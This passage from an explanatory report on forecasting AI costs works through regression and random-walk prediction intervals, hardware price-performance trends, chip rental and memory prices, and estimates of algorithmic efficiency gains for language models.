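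Individual models can also change the slope. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go, using most of the training compute to simulate games. Epoch AI's cost table lists them at $500,000 and $600,000 in October 2017, when most of the other models cost under $20,000. High values near the start of the period raise the left end of the line and flatten it. Removing both models from the 51-model fit raises cost growth from 2.4x to 2.7x. Removing them also raises compute growth since 2018 from 3.3x to 4.2x, as the table above shows.

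Grok 4 raises the estimated growth rate because it is the latest and most expensive model in the cost table. Without it, the estimate for top-five language models falls from 3.9x to 3.6x per year, which lowers a three-year projection by about a fifth.

Whether to drop a model that strongly influences the slope depends on what kind of model it is. There is a good case for leaving out AlphaGo when forecasting the cost of language models, because its developers used compute in an unusual way. Grok 4 is a language model, so the only reason to drop it would be doubt about its estimated cost. A forecaster can publish the slope with and without each influential model so that readers can see how much the slope depends on one estimate.

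### Why the slope's interval is too narrow for a forecast

Projecting from $100 million at the Cottier study's growth rates of 2.0x and 2.9x gives a range of $0.8 billion to $2.4 billion for 2027. This range reflects only uncertainty about the slope. It leaves out uncertainty about the height of the line and how far individual models lie from it.

A prediction interval includes all of these. For a new model released at time t, the variance of the forecast error is

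σ² × [1 + 1/n + (t − mean t)² / Σ (t − mean t)²]

where σ is the typical distance of models from the line and n is the number of models. The 1 stands for the new model's own distance from the line, the 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about the slope. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. More data shrink the last two terms, but the 1 remains however many models the sample has.

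For the 51 models up to 2023, the residual standard deviation σ is about 0.8 orders of magnitude, so a model's cost typically differed from the trend line's value at its release date by a factor of about six. Extending the line to the start of 2027 gives a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 4.4 in each direction for the line itself, and a 90% prediction interval of a factor of about 32 in each direction for a single model.

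The regression line's central forecast for the start of 2027 is about $57 million, far below the $1 billion projection. The line runs through the middle of the frontier sample, and GPT-4 cost about twenty times the line's value at its release date. The $1 billion projection uses the regression's slope but starts from GPT-4, so it assumes that the most expensive model of 2027 will be as far above the average as GPT-4 was. That may be a fair assumption, but the regression doesn't test it. Forecasters who need the cost of the most expensive model should say so and start from record costs, while those who need the cost of a typical frontier model should use the line itself.

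The prediction interval assumes that the errors are independent. But models released close together often share a chip generation, developer or estimation method, so one mistake can affect several cost estimates. The sample then contains less information than its size suggests, and the interval is too narrow. The interval also assumes that growth will continue at a constant rate, an assumption that needs separate tests for breaks in the trend.

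### A random walk with drift

In a regression, an unusually expensive year has no effect on later years, because the forecast always returns to the trend line. Actual costs may stay above the line. If a developer builds a much larger cluster than the trend implied, it still has that cluster the following year, and the cost of its next model may start from that higher level.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, proposed a model for the costs of technologies in which such shocks last. Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of cost in year t. Then

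y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant drift μ plus a random shock n(t), where the shocks are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation K. If K were zero, cost would grow at the same rate every year, as it does on the regression line.

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. Intermediate years cancel out in this average, so the estimate depends only on the first and last values:

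estimated μ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

The forecast for s years ahead is today's value plus s times the estimated drift. The outcome will be today's value plus s times the true drift, plus all the shocks that occur on the way. Subtracting the first from the second gives the forecast error:

error = s × (μ − estimated μ) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+s)

The estimated drift is an average of m changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. Multiplying by s turns that into K²s²/m. The s future shocks add K²s. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add up:

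variance of the error = K² (s + s²/m)

At short horizons, most of the forecast error comes from future shocks. The error from estimating the drift grows faster and becomes equally large when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back.

If K = 0.5, a typical shock multiplies or divides a year's cost by about 1.65. With eight observed yearly changes and a horizon of three years, the forecast error in log cost has a variance of 0.25 × (3 + 9/8), or 1.03, and a standard deviation of 1.02. If K is known, the 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of e^1.99, or about 7. A forecaster who estimates K from the same eight changes must use Student's t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which replaces 1.96 with 2.36 and widens the range to a factor of about 11 each way.

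| Years ahead | 95% range if K is known | 95% range if K is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 2.8 each way | factor of 3.5 each way |
| 2 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 29 |

The central projection for 2027 is $1.4 billion. The three-year range around it is $190 million to $10 billion with K known and $125 million to $15 billion with K estimated. The ends of the slope's interval gave a range of $0.8 billion to $2.4 billion.

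### How well the formula works

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies whose costs had fallen, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. For each technology, they forecast costs from a past year using only the previous five yearly changes, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They did this for every possible starting year and for horizons of up to 20 years, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. On average, random-walk forecasts were also more accurate than those from a regression on time, especially at short horizons.

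The errors were larger than the basic formula allowed, however: the mean squared error was about twice the prediction. Cost changes tended to persist, so that a year of unusually fast change often came before another. The researchers added a term that carries part of each shock into the following year, and matched the observed errors by setting its coefficient to 0.63. In the example above, that widens the three-year range from a factor of 7 to about 12 if K is known, and from 11 to about 20 if it is estimated. (Their correction is approximate for series as short as eight years.)

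They also found that forecasts for those technologies improved with more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most that enough of their series could supply. Older data may help less with training costs, because the growth rate in Epoch AI's table was much lower before 2020.

The right value of K for AI training is uncertain. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K was 0.15 for solar panels, 0.24 for transistors, 0.38 for computer memory and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, and it was generally larger for technologies whose costs changed faster. Training costs change fast enough to make 0.5 plausible. But Farmer and Lafond measured the falling costs of fixed products, such as transistors. The cost of a frontier training run rises because developers choose to buy more computing, and nobody has shown that K follows the same pattern in that case.

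### Choosing between the two models

Epoch AI's cost table allows a direct comparison if one takes the highest cost recorded by the end of each year. The record goes from $200,000 in 2016 to $4 million in 2019, $40 million in 2023 and $500 million in 2025. These ten values give nine yearly changes, with an average growth factor of 2.4x. From the same ten numbers, the two models forecast quite different records for 2028:

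| Model | Central forecast for 2028 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on time | $1.5 billion | factor of 10 each way |
| Random walk with drift | $6.8 billion | factor of about 90 each way |

The central forecasts differ mainly because of Grok 4. The regression line passes well below Grok 4's estimated $500 million cost in 2025, so the regression forecast treats most of that cost as a temporary excess. The random walk starts from $500 million. Its higher forecast is more suitable if Grok 4 set a new normal level of spending, and the regression's lower forecast is more suitable if Grok 4 was exceptional or its cost estimate is too high.

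The random walk's range is so wide because the record moves in jumps. It rose eightfold in 2023, by a quarter in 2024 and tenfold in 2025, and it did not change in three of the nine years. K estimated from these changes is about 1.0, twice the value in the earlier example. But large changes tended to come before or after small ones, with a correlation of about −0.4 between one year's change and the next. Independent shocks would give a correlation near zero, and temporary errors around a steady trend would give −0.5, because an error that raises one year's change lowers the next. This favours the regression, though nine changes are too few to be sure. Neither model suits a record perfectly, because a record can't fall and both ranges extend below $500 million.

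For a collection of separate AI models with rough cost estimates, a regression is usually a better choice than a random walk. Several models appear each year at irregular intervals, and much of the scatter in their costs comes from estimation error and differences between developers, which would not necessarily carry over to the next model. The regression averages over this scatter. A random walk would start from the most recent model, so if that model's cost were overestimated by a factor of three, every later forecast would be too high by the same factor.

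The random walk suits a single quantity that is measured accurately at regular intervals and whose changes tend to last, such as a company's yearly computing bill or the price of a particular chip. A developer that has doubled its computing capacity is unlikely to return to the old trend the following year, so the latest figure is a better starting point for a forecast than the fitted line. If the last several points all lie on the same side of the regression line, the deviations will probably last, and a forecast that starts from the line will begin at the wrong level.

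## Projecting hardware prices

Forecasting training costs requires a trend for training compute and a trend for how much hardware performance a dollar buys. The usual measure of the second is price-performance, a chip's peak speed divided by its price. Published estimates of its growth range from about 1.3x to 1.5x a year. Much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers define speed and price.

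### Choices behind a price-performance series

Common number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Each halving roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, so the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 raised it about eightfold, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for more. A forecaster who fits a line through each chip's speed in its fastest format will therefore extend a gain that can't recur. For example, Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as the P100 did in 2016, and Epoch AI credits it with seventeen times the computation per dollar. With 16-bit speeds for both chips, the gain would be eight- or ninefold.

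One remedy is to keep to one number format throughout. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures performance in 32-bit arithmetic, but this ignores the faster formats that AI developers now use. For its latest estimate, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, and the H100 gets the same score in either format.

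Prices are harder to find than speeds because most AI chips have no single list price. Epoch AI uses reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of large orders to choose one representative price per chip, except for the combined H100 and H200 line, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. For Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centres, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. As with Gemini Ultra's amortised cost, this makes in-house chips look cheap. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, partly because only the H100's price includes its designer's profit. Now that Google sells TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, Epoch AI plans to average the price over all buyers, which could lower the measured price-performance of TPUs even if the chips don't change.

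Inflation makes a smaller difference. Since 2023, price-performance has grown 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars and 45% in nominal dollars. Over three years, these rates compound to factors of 3.3 and 3.0. The lower rate is the right one for forecasting what a company will actually pay.

Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each chip. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) counts each GPU model once, regardless of sales. The price-performance of its 470 GPUs, released between 2006 and 2021, doubled every 2.5 years, or grew 1.32x a year. GPUs popular in machine-learning research improved faster, at 1.40x a year, and the top GPUs of each year improved more slowly, at about 1.26x. Weighting chips by spending instead measures what the average dollar bought. At the end of 2025, it bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent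 on the TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10^12.

### A series that moves in steps

The 1.49x growth factor for price-performance is a spending-weighted estimate. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total performance sold across 24 types of chip by the total amount spent on them. A log-linear regression on those twelve quarters gives growth of 1.49x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. But price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300.

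Recomputing the averages from the published spending data shows how the line and the steps differ. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price:

| Quarter | Blackwell share of spending | Average performance per dollar | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 2024 Q2 | 0% | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.32 | 2.14 |

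Nearly all the growth in the average score came from buyers switching chips, since the scores of individual chips hardly changed. The GB200's score rose from 1.72 to 1.76 in its first year on sale, entirely because of the inflation adjustment. By the end of 2025 the average had reached the GB300's score of 2.33, so moving more spending to the GB300 could barely raise it further. The next rise had to come from a new generation or from cheaper chips such as TPUs.

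A smooth trend line hides large changes in the growth rate. In mid-2024, a forecaster using the first six quarters of data would have predicted a score of about 1.05 for the end of 2025, less than half the actual score. A forecaster who fitted only the last six quarters would expect growth of almost 2x a year to continue, just as the switch to Blackwell was ending. The average also stayed below the trend line for six consecutive quarters and then above it for four, so the interval around 1.49x is probably too narrow and the random-walk error formula suits the series better.

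The GB300 also complicates forecasts of training costs. Its score depends on its 4-bit speed, which is 1.5 times the GB200's, but its 8-bit speed is no higher, so a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic gets none of that gain. Scoring the GB300 at 8 bits and refitting the line lowers growth from 1.49x to 1.40x a year.

If the price of a chip-hour follows price-performance, these rates imply the following costs, three years on, for a 10^26 FLOP run that costs $139 million today:

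| Data used for the rate | Growth factor per year | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, 2023 to mid-2024 | 1.06x | $117 million |
| All GPUs released 2006 to 2021 | 1.32x | $60 million |
| Chips sold, 2023 to 2025, GB300 scored at 8 bits | 1.40x | $51 million |
| Chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49x | $42 million |
| Chips sold, mid-2024 to 2025 | 1.97x | $18 million |

For horizons of a year or two, forecasting the next generation of chips directly is probably better. The forecaster estimates the new chip's performance per dollar and its share of spending each quarter, then averages it with the older chips. If a new chip had twice the GB300's performance per dollar and took half of all spending, the average would rise by 50%. A six-month delay to the launch would delay the whole increase by six months but would not change the smooth line. Over ten years, the jumps between generations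 matter less. From the P100 in 2016 to the GB300 in 2025, performance per dollar rose 37-fold, which is also 1.49x a year.

### Time or cumulative production

Extending any of these rates assumes that hardware improves with the calendar. Moore's law originally described how the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and forecasters have generalised it to the cost of other technologies. If c is the cost of a unit of computing speed, the law is

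c(t) = c(0) × e^(−μt)

where μ is a constant rate of improvement. The main alternative is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs. In this model, cost depends on experience, measured by the total number of units X that manufacturers have ever made:

c = B × X^(−w)

B is a constant and w measures how fast manufacturers learn. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w). *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the cost of Ford's Model T followed this pattern quite well, and that the two laws are not necessarily incompatible.

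They give the same curve whenever production grows exponentially. If X = X(0) × e^(gt), substituting it into Wright's law gives

c(t) = B × X(0)^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with μ = wg. Past data then can't show whether time or experience lowered the cost.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six formulas for forecasting technology costs on 62 technologies, using forecasts from past dates as Farmer and Lafond later did. Their abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), reports that Wright's law "produces the best forecasts, but Moore's law is not far behind". The close result is unsurprising because production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws also tend to err together,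 so when one overestimated a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate at the longest horizons, but few forecasts reached that far.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts for AI chips if production growth changes. Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Combined with price-performance growth of 1.49x a year, that implies a Wright's law exponent w of about 0.33, or a 21% fall in cost for each doubling of capacity. If capacity growth slowed to 2x a year, Wright's law would give an improvement of only 1.26x a year, while Moore's law would still give 1.49x. After three years, hardware would be twice as cost-effective under Wright's law and 3.3 times as cost-effective under Moore's law.

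Wright's law may not apply to AI chips in that form. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design. AI hardware improves mainly through new designs, and the effect for a fixed design has been small. Cumulative sales of the H100 and H200 more than quadrupled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. At 21% per doubling, that would have cut the price by about 40%, but the price fell 13%. Nvidia's production cost may have fallen further, since the price also includes its margin. Capacity is also an awkward measure of experience, because it rises when chips get faster even if factories make no more of them. Production growth has had no clear break to test the laws against, so a forecaster can run both and treat the gap between their forecasts as part of the uncertainty.

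### Purchase prices, rents and manufacturing costs

In the long run, a chip's purchase price, rental price and manufacturing cost should move roughly together, because competition limits how far above cost companies can sell or rent chips. A shortage can make the three diverge for years. Rental prices respond first, since anyone with spare chips can charge whatever the next customer will pay. Purchase prices respond later because they depend on large orders negotiated in advance. Manufacturing cost rises only if suppliers of parts or factory time also raise their prices.

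Nvidia's chips have sold for far more than they cost to make. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers spent about $53 billion on components in 2025, which covers the processor, memory, packaging and final assembly. In the price-performance data, buyers' spending totals $196 billion for that year. The two data sets don't cover quite the same companies, but production seems to have cost around a quarter of what buyers paid. With margins that wide, a designer can absorb higher component costs or raise prices when its costs haven't changed, so the trend in production costs is weak evidence about the trend in prices, and vice versa.

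Amazon's Trainium3 shows how much the choice of price matters. In one inference test, it produced 4% more output than Nvidia's GB300 system but up to 2.28 times as much per dollar, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). Most of the per-dollar advantage comes from Trainium3's lower price. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, attribute the advantage to the chip's design as well as Amazon's cheap supply chain.

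H100 rents have moved against the trend. If customers cared only about FLOP, the rent on an H100 would have to fall as fast as newer chips improved. At 1.49x a year, $2 an hour in 2024 would have become about 90 cents in 2026. Instead, the index of actual transactions that EconoTimes reported stood at $2.74 in mid-October 2026, three times as high. The size of the increase is uncertain because the $2 was an estimate for one large customer, not an earlier value of the same index. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, listed the H100 at $2.00 in 2026, still more than double what the trend implies.

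These rents affect the amortised cost of a training run. Cottier and colleagues depreciated chips by 28% a year, but an H100 that rents for more than it did two years ago has not lost value at that rate. An H100 costs about $52,000 installed in a cluster, twice the price of the bare chip, and earns $24,000 a year at $2.74 an hour if it is never idle. The rent covers the hardware in a little over two years, before electricity and other running costs. An amortised estimate based on the old depreciation rate would treat the chip as losing value quickly, but an owner who uses it for training also gives up the high rent it could earn.

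Memory has become scarce too. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years. That year demand from AI also raised prices in the smartphone, car and games-console industries, which buy memory from the same companies. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to PulseAugur's *epoch.ai*, which summarises Epoch AI's research. Part of that increase came from newer chips carrying more memory, so the share doesn't measure how much the price per gigabyte rose.

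Memory accounted for 63% of component costs, or about a sixth of what buyers paid for a chip. If memory prices rose by half and designers passed on the whole increase, chips would cost about 8% more, cancelling roughly a fifth of an average year's improvement. Rents can depart much further from the long-run trend. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing to raise what customers pay for the most capable models, especially for tasks with very long inputs. For a run that will start within a year, current rents or contract prices are a better guide than the long-run trend, which is better suited to later dates.

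### Why FLOP per dollar misleads for inference

To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory and then do arithmetic with them. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower one sets the pace:

time per step ≈ the larger of (bytes read / memory bandwidth) and (FLOP / peak speed)

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the parameters once takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, takes 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's 8-bit peak. With a single user, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would save nothing.

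Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 300 simultaneous requests. But the chip must also keep a record of each user's preceding text in memory and read it again for every new token. The model leaves only 10 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory for those records. Long conversations fill that space well before 300 users can share the chip.

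The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory (141 gigabytes) and more bandwidth (4.8 terabytes per second). It reads the parameters 43% faster and has about seven times as much room for users' records. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports a measured throughput gain of up to 1.9x. Customers pay more for the extra memory and bandwidth, as GMI Cloud charges $2.60 an hour for an H200, 30% more than for an H100. The price-performance series treats the two as one chip with the H100's specifications, so the 1.49x includes none of this improvement.

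When a model is too large for one chip, the chips that share it exchange intermediate results at every layer, and a slow connection leaves them idle. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two Nvidia systems serving a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The GB300 costs 20% more per hour to own and has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed, which suggests a gain of 1.25x per dollar. The best measured gain was 2.31x. It was larger than the specifications suggested because the GB300 rack's extra memory let it spread the model across its chips in an arrangement that would not fit on the GB200 rack.

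In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and scores each chip as a multiple of the GB300. Li then applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). Capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps and often with long inputs, grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×.

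Dividing one by the other shows that each unit of 8-bit computing became about 1.8 times as useful for agentic work. If 8-bit computing per dollar also rose 1.40x, agentic inference capacity per dollar would have grown about 2.5x that year. This figure is rough because it combines a single year's change in capacity with a three-year trend in purchases. It also applies only to agentic work. For short requests, which need less memory, the gain may have been closer to the growth in FLOP.

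The cost of a token depends partly on how fast each user wants an answer, so no single score can give it. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two tests of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 in total but 161 for each user. If the hourly cost of the hardware is the same, a token costs 61 times as much in the second case. A developer's cost per token can therefore rise even while its hardware improves, if it promises faster answers, and a regression that mixes fast and slow services will attribute that change to the chips.

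## Projecting the cost of training an equally capable model

A forecast of what it will cost to match today's model needs two rates, one for hardware price-performance and one for algorithmic efficiency:

cost after t years = cost today / (a × h)^t

Here h is the factor by which computing per dollar grows each year, about 1.3 to 1.5, and a is the factor by which the training compute needed for fixed performance shrinks each year. Published estimates put a between about 2 and 60, so the projected cost depends far more on a than on h.

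Nobody can observe *a* directly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it as the shift of a curve that shows how capability rises as the same kind of model is trained with more compute. A better method moves the curve to the left, so that each capability needs less compute. To measure the shift, researchers have to know how the old method would have performed at sizes where developers mostly never tried it.

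### A scaling law with a time term

An early estimate came from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7x a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho, collected results for more than 200 models on standard collections of text. The method starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into training it, and adds a term for the date. In simplified form:

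loss = E + A × (compute × a^t)^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, while A and α describe how loss falls as compute grows. The term a^t makes a model from year t equivalent to an older one with a^t times the compute. Fitting the formula to all the models at once puts a at about 2.8x a year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the cumulative gain from that study as 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. This is 2.5x a year over the full eleven years, slightly below the study's own rate. Later models had both better methods and more compute, so the regression can easily attribute gains from one to the other. The paper cites a 2025 critique by Whitfill, who argues that correcting for this may cut the cumulative gain by a factor of ten, which would lower the annual rate only from 2.5x to 2.0x.

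A bigger problem for present use is that the data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. For models with downloadable weights, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability at a constant pretraining loss has risen about half as fast as the best models have improved (95% interval 35 to 75%), so a method based only on loss would miss about half of the improvement.

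### Linking benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues avoided this limit by measuring capability with benchmarks. Their combined scale rests on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and one equation:

score = σ(s × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, s how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the equation to all the scores gives every model a value of C, which the researchers then relate to training compute F:

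C = k × ln(F) + b

In this equation, k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two effects, the researchers estimated k within families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at several sizes, where b should be constant. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To hold C constant, ln(F) must therefore fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, a year, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

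That 6x is the paper's central estimate, and twelve Meta models largely determine it:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Fall in compute per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

If more compute adds little capability, more of the progress must come from algorithms, so a small k means a large a. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out, and give an overall range of 1x to 50x. Following the models with the best algorithms for their date, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

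### Tracking the cheapest model to reach a score

A more direct approach needs no scaling law. For each score on some index, the researcher finds the model that reached it with the least training compute so far, and fits a line through the successive record-holders. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this for models from 2023 to 2025. It used Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. The results varied enormously from score to score:

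| Score reached | Record-holders | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210x |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17x |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26x |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17x |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2x |

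A weighted average of the logarithms, with weights the author chose by judgment, gives 57x, rounded to 60x in the title. The median is 16x. Leaving out only the score of 45 lowers the weighted average to about 25x, so the headline figure depends heavily on seven months of data at one threshold. The author's overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

The analysis measures how quickly followers can reproduce what a leader has already done. Followers know in advance that the goal is reachable, and they can train on text generated by the leader's model, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled. Including them seems right for forecasting what a competitor will pay, because the competitor will use whatever help is available. However, a distilled model's cost doesn't include the cost of training the expensive model it learned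 from.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a critic argued that the result came from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used compute wastefully. The author reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Newer models can look more capable than they are, because developers increasingly train for popular benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Errors in the compute estimates also matter, because the method selects the lowest figure at each score. An early version gave 200x because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

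The critic also noted that newer models reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to inference. In the author's own check, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40x reduction per year. But the newer model cost more to run because it used many more tokens per answer.

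The critic and the author disagreed about method but had similar expectations. The critic's forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13x, compared with the author's 20x. Ho and colleagues had tried the same approach in an appendix and found rates from 2x to 400x, with a median near 10x, but they considered the approach unreliable. A catch-up rate of 10x to 20x is better supported than one of 60x.

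### From fewer FLOP to fewer dollars

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. At 6x a year, it will take 10^25 once 6^t equals 10:

t = log(10) / log(6) = 1.3 years

Over those 1.3 years, hardware improving at 1.49x a year makes each FLOP cheaper by a factor of about 1.67. The $139 million run from the earlier example would then cost $139 million / (10 × 1.67), or $8.3 million. The dollar cost falls by a factor of 6 × 1.49, or 8.9, each year, so it drops tenfold in just over a year.

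| Fall in compute per year | Time to a tenfold fall in compute | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8x | 2.2 years | $33 million | $7.8 million |
| 6x | 1.3 years | $16 million | $1.7 million |
| 16x | 10 months | $5.8 million | $240,000 |
| 60x | 7 months | $1.6 million | $17,000 |

The last row is hard to believe. It would mean matching a 10^26 FLOP model within two years with a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3. The rate behind it was measured over a few months, while developers were adopting reasoning models, and probably can't continue for years.

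The dollar figures also assume that the cheaper recipe achieves the same chip utilisation as the original. If it relied on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation where the original run achieved 40%, the $8.3 million would become $33 million. The figures cover only the final training run and exclude the cost of the research that found the better method.

Even the figures in the middle of the table assume a constant rate of progress, and there are signs that the rate is changing. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew about twice as fast after spring 2024 as before. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Larger training runs also lower loss and raise capability, so neither finding isolates algorithmic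 progress, but both make the past decade's average rate a doubtful guide to next year.

### Innovations that help only at large scale

All these projections treat a as one number that applies to every developer. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by removing modern components one at a time from a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together they saved 7.9x relative to an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, which is less than the 21.7x obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76x, far below 22,000x.

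The missing gains seem to come from scale. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to each. Let the part of the loss that training can remove fall as A × F^(−α) for the old design and B × F^(−β) for the new one. The old design matches the new one when it has enough compute F′ that A × F′^(−α) = B × F^(−β). Solving for F′ and dividing by F gives the saving:

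F′ / F = (A / B)^(1/α) × F^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a larger exponent for Transformers, so the saving grows with F. In their experiments, it rose from 7.9x at an easy target to 29x at a harder one. Extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the typical budget in 2023, the saving from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers was 352x. A better balance between model size and training data, which also helps more at larger scales, multiplied the saving by another 3.7. With the remaining improvements, the total saving was 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The first two changes accounted for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

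Measured progress can therefore continue without any new ideas. A modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year just because developers keep training larger Transformers, but the same sequence of models shows no growth in advantage over a slightly older Transformer. So a quoted value of *a* means little unless the forecaster knows which older method is the baseline.

Algorithmic progress has been much slower for developers with little compute. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20x over a decade, less than the 32x they attribute to hardware. Someone who applies a frontier rate to a university laboratory will overestimate how fast its costs fall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to exploit them.

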